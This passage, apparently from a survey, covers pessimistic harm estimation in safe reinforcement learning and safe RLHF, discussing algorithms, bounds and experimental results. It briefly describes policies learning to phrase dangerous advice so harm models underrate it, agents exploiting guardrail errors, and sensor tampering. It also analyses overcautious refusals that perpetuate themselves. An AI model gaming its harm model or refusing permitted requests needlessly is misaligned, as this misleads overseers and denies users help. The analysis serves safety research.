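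A small error in the harm estimate can also disrupt training. For a fixed policy, the best value of λ (the weight on harm) is infinite if harm is above the limit and zero if it is below. An estimate slightly on the wrong side of the limit therefore moves λ in the wrong direction, and the next policy update weights harm incorrectly.

But the premise is only true of errors that shift every score by the same amount. Reward models make different errors on different replies, which changes the ranking. These errors cause overoptimization, because training favors the replies that the reward model ranks too high. This is why, in the sleeping-medicine example, the designer who was pessimistic only about harm ended up with the long, flattering answer. So reward models can't be trusted to rank replies correctly.

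A narrower claim still holds: a shift in the scores of all replies is harmless in a reward model but dangerous in a harm model. Unfortunately, an ensemble cannot detect a shift that all its members share.

### How training lowers the harm estimate

When the harm limit restricts the policy, λ is above zero, and each unit reduction in estimated harm is worth λ units of reward. Training then pushes the policy toward low harm estimates as well as high reward estimates. Advocates of reward-side pessimism expect less trouble from the harm model because a reply well within the limit gains nothing from a lower harm score, but this reasoning applies only while the limit does not restrict the policy.

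Wu and colleagues describe the result with an inequality. If Q is the true future harm of an action and ε is an error that averages zero, then

E[minimum over actions of (Q + ε)] ≤ minimum over actions of Q.

Selection favors actions whose harm the model underestimates, which is the optimizer's curse applied to harm. In a task with many steps, these underestimates can also spread to earlier steps, as overestimated Q-values do. A harm model that scores a whole chat reply at once avoids this spread, but selection still favors replies whose harm it underestimates.

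This premise holds up well, but the same selection effect also inflates reward estimates. The premise therefore supports adjusting harm estimates but gives no reason to leave reward estimates unadjusted.

### Harms that cannot be undone

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio states the third premise in its strongest form in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He lists "confidently wrong predictions about the harm that some actions could yield" among the things we must avoid from a superintelligent AI. A user who gets a needless refusal can often ask again or look elsewhere, but if a system wrongly predicts that an action is safe and the action kills people, correcting the estimate later won't help them.

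Irreversibility is a reason to give severe harm a large weight, but a designer can do that without adjusting the harm estimates. Irreversibility supports pessimism more directly when a single mistake would be catastrophic and the system has had no chance to learn how reliable its estimates are.

This argument also applies to only some of what harm models score. The test prompts published with Safe RLHF cover eight categories, including physical harm, crime, insults and pornography. An insulting reply is bad, but it rarely does permanent damage, so the argument gives little support for raising uncertain harm scores by the same rule in every category.

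### An upper bound on harm during training

Wu and colleagues studied policies that learn from data collected by earlier versions of the policy. Reusing old data is efficient but makes estimates of future harm less accurate. To measure the error, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the harm that occurred with the estimate. A standard Lagrangian method severely underestimated harm and did poorly at keeping harm within the limit.

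Their remedy was to train several harm networks on the same data, starting from different random weights, and to use an upper confidence bound:

upper bound = mean of the networks' estimates + k × their standard deviation.

This bound takes the place of the plain harm estimate when training updates the policy and λ.

Suppose four networks estimate an action's harm at 8, 9, 11 and 12. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. If the bound is the mean plus k standard deviations and the limit is 12, the action passes at k = 0.5, where the bound is 10.8, and fails at k = 2, where it is 13.2.

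On a simulated hopping robot, the adjustment turned the underestimate of harm into an overestimate. On a navigation task where harm was rare, the bound did not exceed the true harm early in training, because the networks had few harmful events to learn from. This exception is worrying because rare harms are often the ones designers most want to catch.

The adjustment also shrinks the set of permitted policies. If the bound really is above the true harm, every policy that meets the adjusted limit is safe, but some safe policies fail it. Lowering k would readmit them at the risk of readmitting unsafe ones. Wu and colleagues instead try to reduce the disagreement between the networks. They add a quadratic penalty to the objective, which has the effect of replacing λ in the policy update with

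max(0, λ − b × (limit − upper bound)),

where b is a positive constant. If λ is 2 and b is 10, a policy that is 0.1 below the limit faces a price of 1, and a policy that is 0.1 above it faces a price of 3. This stops the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit, so it settles near a good solution and collects most of its new data there. The networks then agree more closely about that region, and the upper bound moves down towards the true harm.

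The excess caution fades because the policy keeps gathering evidence. If a developer trains a harm model once and then optimizes a chat assistant against it, the harm model gets no new evidence, so the margin stays as wide as it started.

In the 2024 experiments, the combined method did better than earlier methods that reuse old data, and it matched the best methods that don't, while using far fewer samples. Setting k to zero led to many more violations, and on two tasks the policy never settled within the limit. Setting k too high reduced reward. The researchers also tested the method on an advertising platform, using 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers. The aim was to maximize advertisers' payments while meeting each advertiser's target return, and the policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week it brought in 226 units of payment, while the best competing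 method brought in 96. It missed the return target 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the competing methods.

So a harm-side margin need not reduce reward in practice, although with a 17.3% violation rate it is far from guaranteeing safety. The learner in these tasks observed each harm directly, as a robot's speed or an advertiser's return, and was uncertain only about the future total. Chat assistants have a further problem, because a learned model has to classify each reply as harmful or not.

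In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use a similar division for robots that learn from a fixed dataset. They train the harm estimate pessimistically and the reward estimate with implicit Q-learning, an established offline method. They also keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data, and prove a limit on how much more harm it can cause, which depends on how far the two policies differ. Staying close to the data also limits errors in reward, so the method doesn't rely on pessimism about harm alone.

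### Training under a stricter limit, then testing

Chittepu and colleagues applied harm-side pessimism to language models in High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the source of the t-test bound described earlier. The method first divides the prompts into a training set and a held-out set. It then trains a policy to maximize reward under an inflated version of the harm limit:

mean harm + K × (standard deviation of harm) ≤ τ.

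Next, it samples replies to the held-out prompts and calculates an upper bound on their mean harm. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

The inflation is there because training checks the limit many times on the same data, and a policy may eventually meet it by luck. The researchers set K to 4t/√B + 2t/√n, where B is the number of replies in a training batch, n is the number of held-out prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With a batch of 100, 4,000 held-out prompts and 90% confidence, K is about 0.56. If the harm scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the limit is 0, the training target is a mean of −2.2 or lower, but a policy passes the final test with any mean below about −0.08, so nearly all the caution is in the training stage.

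The guarantee holds because the method can return a policy that breaks the limit only if the true mean is above the limit and the upper bound is below it. With a 90% bound, this happens at most 10% of the time. The proof assumes that users' prompts will resemble the held-out ones, but Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

GPT-4o-mini judged replies from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to 100 unseen prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each method gave the better reply.

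| Model and quality judged | HC-RLHF | Tie | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time, so the harmlessness result for Llama is only suggestive. The helpfulness result is statistically stronger but harder to explain. A stricter harm limit removes policies and adds none, so it can't raise the highest reward available. Yet the learned reward model also gave HC-RLHF higher scores, in 70% of the cases where both Llama models gave safe replies. Some of the gain probably came from a difference in how well the two training runs optimized reward, not from pessimism.

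The researchers also trained Llama once with each method at each of five harm limits. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met those of −9 and −12. In a separate experiment, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B with a limit of 0, and no run exceeded it. If the true failure rate were 10%, thirty successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so this result reasonably supports the promised rate. But every trained policy also passed the held-out test, so the trials include no case of the test stopping a bad one.

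All these successes and failures depend on the learned harm model. The held-out prompts are new to the policy, but the policy was trained throughout to get low scores from this harm model. If it has learned to phrase dangerous advice in a way that the harm model underrates, the same phrasing will help it pass the test. Human labels for the held-out replies, or a separately trained harm model, could reveal the problem.

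The fallback isn't necessarily safe either. HC-RLHF counts "No Solution Found" as safe by definition, but the base model may produce a lot of harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that its harm model rated only 55% of the starting model's replies as safe.

### Where zero is on the harm scale

A second weakness is that comparisons alone don't determine the zero point of the harm scores. Adding five points to every score would make many policies fail a limit of zero, and subtracting five would make many unsafe ones pass. Safe RLHF uses its safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point, but HC-RLHF drops those labels and trains its harm model only on comparisons.

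Without the labels, nothing ties a score of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Zero may simply mark a typical reply from the starting model. The harm model in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* also used the standard Bradley–Terry loss, and the starting model's replies scored about zero on average, as we would expect if that were the case. HC-RLHF's comparisons with Safe RLHF can still hold, because both methods used the same harm model, but a mean score below zero doesn't establish that a policy is safe.

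Ensembles don't solve the problem. Harm models trained only on comparisons could end up with different, arbitrary zero points, and their disagreement would then make the harm scores of harmless replies look uncertain.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that even Safe RLHF's labels may fail to keep zero in place. They imagine two safe replies, one slightly more harmful than the other. The safety labels push both scores below zero, but the comparisons push the more harmful reply's score up. Let the safer reply's score be fixed at −0.9 and the other's be C. With N comparisons and K safety labels, the terms in the loss that involve C are

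−N log σ(C + 0.9) − K log σ(−C).

Setting the derivative to zero gives N/K = σ(C)(1 + e^(C + 0.9)). Comparing every pair among five replies gives N = 10 and K = 5, so N/K = 2 and the best-fitting score C for this safe reply is about 0.1. Because that score is above zero, the harm model classifies the reply as unsafe.

This result depends on holding the safer reply's score at −0.9. If training can lower that score too, it can satisfy both the comparisons and the labels by making both scores negative and keeping a gap between them. The ratio is also 0.5 only when the data contain two replies per prompt and one comparison between them. The example shows that the two parts of the loss can conflict, but not that they usually do.

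Pandit and colleagues have better evidence that Safe RLHF's harm model is too strict on some inputs. They collected the Safe RLHF assistant's replies to 1,000 prompts, many of which involved sensitive words or attempts to get around safety training. Safe RLHF's harm model rated only 94 of the replies safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of them. A new harm model, trained on 2,500 replies that people had labeled safe or unsafe, rated 786 safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The older model therefore flagged at least 628 replies that the experts considered safe. It wrongly flagged, for example, a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith.

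The older model let through 8 replies that the experts considered unsafe, and the new one let through 72. A designer who cares only about overlooked harm might still prefer the older model, even though its caution comes from a poor zero point and oversensitivity to certain words, not from any estimate of uncertainty. Adding a pessimistic margin to the older model would flag even more safe replies and could catch at most 8 more unsafe ones in this sample. The new model has an advantage on these prompts because its developers trained it on similar material. But its absolute labels also give a limit a clear meaning, which a designer needs in order to choose a sensible margin.

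### Rare harms and uncertain estimates

A limit on average harm can permit a policy that is usually harmless and occasionally terrible. Suppose policy A causes one unit of harm with every reply, while policy B causes none in 99% of replies and 100 units in the rest. Both average one unit. A designer might reasonably prefer A even if the harm estimates are exact, so this preference is an aversion to rare bad outcomes and not pessimism about the estimates. A pessimist would also raise the estimated harm of a third policy that causes the same harm every time, if five harm models disagreed about how much.

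HC-RLHF blurs this distinction. Wu and colleagues use the standard deviation between networks that judge the same action, which reflects doubt about the estimate. HC-RLHF uses the standard deviation between different replies judged by one harm model, so its stricter training limit also discourages variation in harm. In the training formula, the benefit of reducing a reply's harm by one unit is proportional to 1 + K × (harm − mean harm)/(standard deviation). When K is 0.56, this benefit is negative for replies whose harm is more than 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the formula discourages making them even safer.

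*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* addresses rare harms directly by comparing the full distribution of harm scores with that of the starting policy. Let Q(q) be the score that a fraction q of a policy's replies fall below. The ideal is for the trained policy to have a lower Q than the starting policy at every q, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. In practice the method requires a minimum amount of total improvement:

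∫₀¹ w(q) × max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_trained(q)) dq ≥ κ.

The weights w(q) determine how much each reply counts. Equal weights count all replies equally, while conditional value at risk (CVaR) counts only the worst replies, up to a chosen share of the total.

The formula subtracts one policy's scores from the other's, so adding a constant to every harm score has no effect, and the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point. But because the comparison is relative, the method guarantees only an improvement on the starting policy, which may have been quite harmful.

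The formula also leaves out any part of the distribution that gets worse. Suppose training lowers harm by 20 points across the safer half and raises it by 15 points across the more harmful half. With equal weights, the formula gives an improvement of 10, which meets the researchers' κ of 10 even though the worst replies are now worse. The paper's guarantee about rare harms requires these increases in harm to disappear, and the paper reports that they typically approach zero by the end of training. If the worst replies had more weight, this example would no longer meet the threshold.

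The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of several weightings. The middle column below gives the share of replies that the harm model rated safe. The last column shows how GPT-4o-mini compared each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that request harmful content.

| Method | Rated safe | Less harmful / tie / more harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
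| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| CVaR | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

Equal weights brought no clear improvement over a limit on average harm, and CVaR's lead on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between runs. CVaR reduced the worst harm scores, but its average harm was higher than Safe RLHF's and its replies won less often on reward. Exponential weights look better, since they raised the share of safe replies while being about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

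None of these weightings protects against a faulty harm model. If the model gives a catastrophic reply a low harm score, that reply is not counted among the worst outcomes, however heavily the designer weights them.

### Bounding harm across plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a form of pessimism that considers whole theories of how the world works. When several theories fit the evidence and one of them is true, averaging their predictions can miss a danger that only a minority of them, including the true one, predict. The highest estimate of the probability of harm is never below the true probability, because the true theory's estimate is among those compared. Since some theories fit the evidence better than others, the proposal considers only the sufficiently plausible ones.

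The method starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A safety filter, which the researchers call a guardrail, blocks an action if any theory in this set gives the action too high a probability of harm. The following numbers are invented.

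| Theory | Probability of theory | Probability of harm | Fraction compared with α |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by each theory's probability, is 0.086. With α = 0.2, the set contains only A and B, and the highest prediction is 0.02. With α = 0.1, it also contains C, and the estimate is 0.30. With α = 0.04, it contains all four theories, and the estimate is 0.90. So a large α can make an estimate that is meant to be cautious less cautious than the weighted average.

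The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest prediction in the set is never below the true probability of harm, even if the system's changing behavior affects the data. For independent observations from an unchanging source, the researchers have a simpler rule, which multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted harm and uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. After enough data, this prediction is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem gives no bound on how much data is needed. In the table, this rule selects theory D.

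Taking the highest prediction of harm is especially useful when someone could tamper with the evidence. One theory may predict whether harm occurs, while another predicts whether a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, and more data won't show which is right. An average could give too little weight to the theory about real harm. With a small enough α, the set is very likely to contain both theories, so the system can avoid the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

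Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent seeks high payouts, but a payout above a threshold makes the machine explode, which kills the agent and ends the episode. The payouts depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely possibilities. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with a very low α rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With a high α, they rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, guardrails with a high α usually underestimated that probability.

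Intermediate values of α did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The average-based guardrail also prevented all deaths when its harm threshold was low enough. It lacks the formal guarantee, but getting 95% assurance from that guarantee in this small problem would require α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and at that level the guardrail blocks nearly everything. A realistic set of theories would be much larger, so α would have to be even smaller.

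The guarantee also fails if the true theory isn't among those considered. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the proposal, asks whether anyone can enforce such a condition without already assuming what the guarantee is supposed to establish. Bengio and colleagues don't know how to limit overcaution, and they note that simple theories which fit any amount of data may still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest letting a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior. The other difficulties they list are calculating the probabilities, searching for the most alarming plausible theory, working with incomplete theories and turning a written definition of harm into something measurable. A neural network would also have to approximate all this, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors, which would bring the optimizer's curse into the mechanism meant to guard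 against it.

A later design, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), compares the risk of harm from answering with the risk from staying silent. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. Designers choose a conservative threshold to allow for errors in the estimate. Raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, and raising it from 10% to 20% adds 0.81. With a threshold of 1, the system would answer in both cases, whereas a fixed 5% limit on the probability of harm would block the second answer even though the risk is already 10% if the system stays silent.

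## Pessimism about harm with optimism about reward while a system is learning

While a system can still gather data, uncertainty about an action's reward is a reason to try the action as well as a reason for caution, because trying it provides evidence of what it is worth. A system that overestimates the reward tries the action and corrects its estimate after a disappointing result, but one that underestimates the reward avoids the action, gets no new data about it and may never discover the error. Optimism, which means raising uncertain reward estimates, makes the system try actions it knows little about, so it can discover errors in both directions.

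Trying an uncertain action reveals its harm as well as its reward, but the system learns about the harm only by causing it. A designer therefore has a reason to raise the estimates of both. Optimism about reward leads the system to try promising actions, and pessimism about harm keeps those trials safe.

The argument for optimism depends on real feedback. If a developer trains a policy against a fixed reward model, repeated trials return the same mistaken scores, and raising uncertain rewards would make overoptimization worse.

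*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice flying a model helicopter, who stays low enough to land it safely by switching it off and flies higher only as their skill improves. The paper's algorithm adds a bonus for exploring, but requires that the system can get back to its starting point with at least a set probability. It uses a lower bound on that probability because an average can overstate the chance of getting back. Suppose a rover enters a crater whose slope has a 50% chance of being climbable. Averaging over whether it is climbable gives every attempt a 50% chance of success, which implies that the rover will get out if it keeps trying, when there is actually a 50% chance that it is stuck for good.

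### OptPess-LP step by step

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, combine the two attitudes in an algorithm called OptPess-LP. It learns over K episodes of H steps each, in a task with S possible situations and A possible actions. The harm limit τ applies to a policy's expected total harm in an episode. The designer supplies a baseline policy with a known expected harm c⁰, which is below τ. Before each episode, the algorithm goes through these steps:

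1. It uses the past episodes to estimate the reward and harm of each action in each situation, and the probability of each situation that could follow.
2. It calculates the uncertainty of each estimate as β = √(Z/N). N is the number of times it has tried that action in that situation at that step of an episode, and Z depends on the size of the task and the confidence wanted.
3. It adds a bonus of α × β to each reward estimate.
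4. It adds a margin of (1 + HS) × β to each harm estimate. The multiplier is large because the algorithm may also be wrong about where an action leads, and therefore about all the harm that follows.
5. It keeps only the policies whose total harm, calculated from the raised estimates, is at most τ.
6. It picks the policy with the highest total raised reward, runs it for one episode and adds the results to its data.

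The "LP" stands for linear programming, the standard technique that finds the best policy in the last step.

In the early episodes, the margins are so large that even the baseline can fail the test. The algorithm runs the baseline anyway until the baseline's raised harm drops below the midpoint between c⁰ and τ. From then on, policies close to the baseline also pass. As data accumulate, the margins shrink and the algorithm can move further from the baseline.

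### The baseline and the reward bonus

A learner that starts with no data and no baseline has no way to choose a safe first action. A baseline doesn't have to earn much reward, but its harm must be strictly below the limit, because one exactly at the limit leaves no room to try anything else.

The size of the gap between the limit and the baseline's harm also determines how optimistic the algorithm must be. Suppose the limit is 3, the best safe policy has a reward of 10 and a harm of 3, and the baseline has a reward of 4 and a harm of 1. If the margin on the best policy's harm is 0.5, its raised harm is 3.5 and it fails the test. (For simplicity, the baseline has no margin here.) A mixture that follows the best policy with probability g, and the baseline otherwise, passes if

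3.5g + 1(1 − g) ≤ 3,

so g can be at most 0.8. The proof needs this mixture to appear at least as good as the best policy really is. That takes a bonus b on the best policy's reward such that 0.8(10 + b) + 0.2 × 4 = 10, which gives b = 1.5. In general,

b = margin × (best reward − baseline reward)/(τ − c⁰).

If the baseline's harm is 2.5 instead of 1, the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5 and the necessary bonus rises from 1.5 to 6. When the gap is narrow, the permitted policies can depart from the baseline only rarely, so those departures need a larger bonus to be attractive. OptPess-LP uses α = 1 + SH + 4H(1 + SH)/(τ − c⁰), which has the same gap in the denominator.

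With a bonus this large, the reward plus bonus of the policy the algorithm picks is always at least as high as the best safe policy's true reward. Either the chosen policy really is that good, or this total is high because of uncertainty, in which case running the policy reduces the uncertainty.

### Guarantees and later versions

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ for any small δ the designer chooses, every policy that OptPess-LP runs is within the harm limit. Over K episodes, its total regret, measured against the best safe policy, grows roughly in proportion to √K, so the average regret per episode roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The guarantee covers expected harm, so a policy that satisfies it can still have a harmful episode.

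The algorithm can be very slow in practice. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) ran it in *DOPE* and found that it kept to the baseline for long stretches. One of their tests has only three situations, two actions and six steps per episode, with a limit of 3 and a baseline harm of 0.6. For a run of a million episodes at 95% confidence, Liu and colleagues' formulas require the algorithm to follow the baseline for at least 219,000 episodes before trying anything else.

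Bura and colleagues' own method, DOPE, uses smaller harm margins and adds a second kind of optimism: it plans with whichever description of the environment gives the highest expected reward among those that fit the data. In their tests, it learned faster than OptPess-LP and never exceeded the limit. Starting from a less cautious baseline reduced regret slightly further.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) shrink the margins again in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, with a version called DOPE+. DOPE multiplies the uncertainty about what happens next by 2H, in case a mistake about the next situation changes the harm on every remaining step. Yu and colleagues show that such large changes can't happen at every step of the same episode, so they replace 2H with 8√H plus some further terms. The multiplier 8√H is smaller than 2H only in episodes of more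 than 16 steps. In a test with three situations and 200,000 episodes of 30 steps each, DOPE+ had less regret than DOPE, and both stayed within the limit.

The main terms of the three regret bounds, without constants and logarithms, are:

| Method | Regret bound | Policies over the harm limit |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c⁰) | None |
| DOPE | H³√(S²AK)/(τ − c⁰) | None |
| DOPE+ | H²·⁵√(S²AK)/(τ − c⁰) | None |

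No method can guarantee regret below the order of H¹·⁵√(SAK), even without a harm limit. When the gap τ − c⁰ is a fixed fraction of H, the DOPE+ bound exceeds this minimum only by a factor of about √S. So when such a task has few states, pessimism about harm need not slow learning much in the long run, although regret can still be high in the early episodes.

### How a safe set grows

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, shows more directly how a learner can work outwards from known safe points. It assumes that similar settings have similar results. The original version keeps a measured quantity above a minimum, but the same reasoning works for a harm limit. If u(x) is an upper bound on the harm of setting x, and harm changes by at most L per unit of distance, then another setting x′ is safe whenever

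u(x) + L × |x − x′| ≤ harm limit.

Suppose a designer wants to increase a robot's speed, the harm limit is 3, and harm changes by at most 2 for each unit of speed. At speed 1, the upper bound on harm is 1.0. That leaves 2.0 units of harm to spare, so every speed up to 2 is safe. The designer tests speed 2 and gets an upper bound of 1.6, which extends the safe set to 2.7. A test at 2.7 gives an upper bound of 2.4, which extends the safe set to 3.0. The steps get shorter as harm approaches the limit.

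SafeOpt considers settings that might have the highest reward and settings that might enlarge the safe set, and tests whichever has the widest confidence interval. With high probability, it never tests an unsafe setting and ends up close to the best one it can reach safely. But it may miss a better setting beyond a dangerous range. If speeds of 3.5 to 4.5 are dangerous, for example, it will never get from slower speeds to speeds of 5 to 6, even if those are safe and useful. Its safety also depends on L. If the designer underestimates how quickly harm can rise and sets L too low, SafeOpt can mark dangerous settings as safe.

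### Optimism about both sides

Some researchers accept a few violations in return for faster learning. OptCMDP, one of the methods that Bura and colleagues tested, assumes the most favorable rewards and harms that fit the data. In a simulation of video streaming, it learned fastest but went well over the limit on the use of a fast connection. Going over that kind of limit for a while may be acceptable, but it would be much harder to accept if the limit were on injuries.

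Liu and colleagues also offer a method for designers who know that some safe policy exists but don't know which one. It lowers uncertain harm estimates and compensates by tightening the limit by an amount that shrinks as learning proceeds. The total violation stays below a fixed amount however long the learner runs. But in that total, an episode below the limit can cancel out one above it, and Yu and colleagues warn that learners judged by such totals can keep moving back and forth across the limit.

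In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) present ORAC, a method that explores optimistically during training but trains a risk-averse policy for deployment. When it explores, ORAC raises its estimates of uncertain rewards and lowers its estimates of uncertain harms. The researchers compared it with a risk-averse method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route causes 2 units of harm, or 20 if a guard is there, while the long route always causes 4. The harm limit is 5. If the guard is there 15% of the time, the short route averages 4.7, which is under the limit, but it causes 20 in the worst 5% of cases, so a risk-averse policy should take the long route.

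| Chance of a guard | WCSAC finds the long route | ORAC finds the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% of runs | 100% of runs |
| 10% | 30% of runs | 80% of runs |

With ten runs per setting, neither difference is conclusive alone, but both are in the same direction. In its failed runs, WCSAC got stuck without taking either route. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the harm of the long route and so didn't explore it enough. If they are right, the overestimate kept WCSAC from collecting the data that would have corrected it. WCSAC guards against rare bad outcomes rather than uncertainty in its estimates, but adding a margin for that uncertainty could have the same effect.

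ORAC's advantage was smaller in more realistic tasks. In a simulation of a building's energy use, it reduced the penalty for drawing power from the grid from 1,418 to 1,299. Harm in the worst 5% of cases was 703 for ORAC and 700 for WCSAC, both under the limit of 720. ORAC doesn't guarantee safety during training, which matters much more on a real road than in a simulator.

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study a learner that doesn't know the limit itself, such as a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. Their algorithm estimates the limit from experience and then assumes either the strictest or the most lenient plausible value. In both versions, regret and total violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. They conclude that the strict version has fewer violations and more regret. Their bounds support the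 claim about regret, but the evidence on violations is weaker because, with several limits, the bound on violations can be higher for the strict version. The results are also purely theoretical, and upper bounds don't show how the two versions would compare in practice. The results do show that pessimism doesn't guarantee zero violations when the learner starts without a safe baseline or a fixed limit.

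### Confining caution to uncertain and harmful actions

A designer can apply pessimism about harm more selectively instead of giving it up. Harm models that overestimate harm everywhere, such as those trained with a fixed margin, can make all actions look about equally bad, so the policy gets little guidance about which changes would make it safer. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an uncertainty-modulated critic, a network that predicts future harm. The method measures how strongly each recorded action would affect the critic's parameters and treats a strong effect as a sign of uncertainty. It multiplies the term that makes the critic conservative by log(1 + u), where u is this measure of uncertainty, and doubles that weight when predicted harm is above average.

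The table compares this critic with one that is conservative everywhere, on six simulated robot tasks.

| Task (harm limit) | Conservative critic: reward, harm | Modulated critic: reward, harm |
|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
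| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

The modulated critic had less harm than the conservative critic in five of the six tasks and more reward in four, although many of the differences are small compared with the variation in the results. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations. In CarButton1, that figure is relative to an agent with no harm limit, and the modulated critic had 8% more harm there than the conservative one. The modulated critic's average harm was over the limit in four tasks. So selective caution seems to give a better balance of reward and harm, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that OptPess-LP has.

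The critic also corrects its most uncertain harm estimates by copying from its confident estimates for similar actions. Without this step, harm was higher in all six tasks. But the step could lead the critic to miss a rare harmful action that resembles harmless ones.

### Why refusals can perpetuate themselves

These methods assume that the learner keeps getting evidence about harm. But when a chat assistant refuses a request, nobody learns whether an answer would have been harmful. David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long studied this kind of one-sided feedback in the early 1990s under the name "apple tasting". The taster finds out whether an apple is good only by accepting it.

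Suppose an assistant answers a type of question only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm is below 5%. It has given 20 such answers, all harmless, which puts the upper bound at about 14%, so it refuses. It needs 59 harmless answers to bring the bound below 5%, but because it has stopped answering, the count stays at 20. Pessimism about harm therefore tends to make needless refusals permanent. If the assistant had instead underestimated the harm, it would have kept answering, and reports of harm could have corrected the mistake.

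The usual remedy is to answer a few of the requests that look harmful. Suppose an assistant would refuse 10,000 requests, and its refusals rest on 25 separate mistakes, each of which a single answer would correct. If it answers a random fraction p of these requests, it makes about 25/p needless refusals before it has corrected all the mistakes, and gives about 10,000p risky answers. The total of needless refusals and risky answers is lowest at p = 5%, with about 500 of each. If a risky answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the best fraction is 0.5%, which means about 50 risky answers and up to 5,000 needless refusals. When the possible harm is severe, even a well-designed learner will make many needless refusals, and when it is catastrophic, it may be right never to test.

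Whether a pessimistic system can make such trials depends on whether the limit applies to average harm or to each reply. OptPess-LP limits a policy's average harm, so it can occasionally take an uncertain action even if the worst case would be bad. If the limit is an average harm of 0.03 and the worst possible answer has a harm of 1, an assistant that otherwise refuses everything can answer 3% of requests without exceeding the limit. If the limit applied to each reply, the assistant would keep refusing.

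In one respect, the apple-tasting comparison also makes the problem look worse than it is, because a developer can gather evidence about refused requests by having the model draft an answer and showing it to an expert instead of the user. This works well when the harm is visible in the text, as with a wrong dose, but less well when the harm depends on what the user would have done with the answer.

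Other parts of the analogy fail too. OptPess-LP and its successors count how often they have tried each action in each situation, but an assistant rarely sees the same conversation twice, and the number of possible conversations is so large that the regret bounds become meaningless. SafeOpt assumes smooth change, which is doubtful for text because moving a decimal point can turn a safe dose into a fatal one.

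### Safe exploration with human feedback

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns directly from human judgments, without counting situations. Every policy used during training must meet the harm limits on average, including the slightly altered copies that the method tries out to find improvements. Like OptPess-LP, the method needs a safe starting point, here a model that already meets every limit by some margin. Such a model may not be available, since a starting model can give many unsafe replies.

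The method maximizes

reward + η × log(distance from the harm limit),

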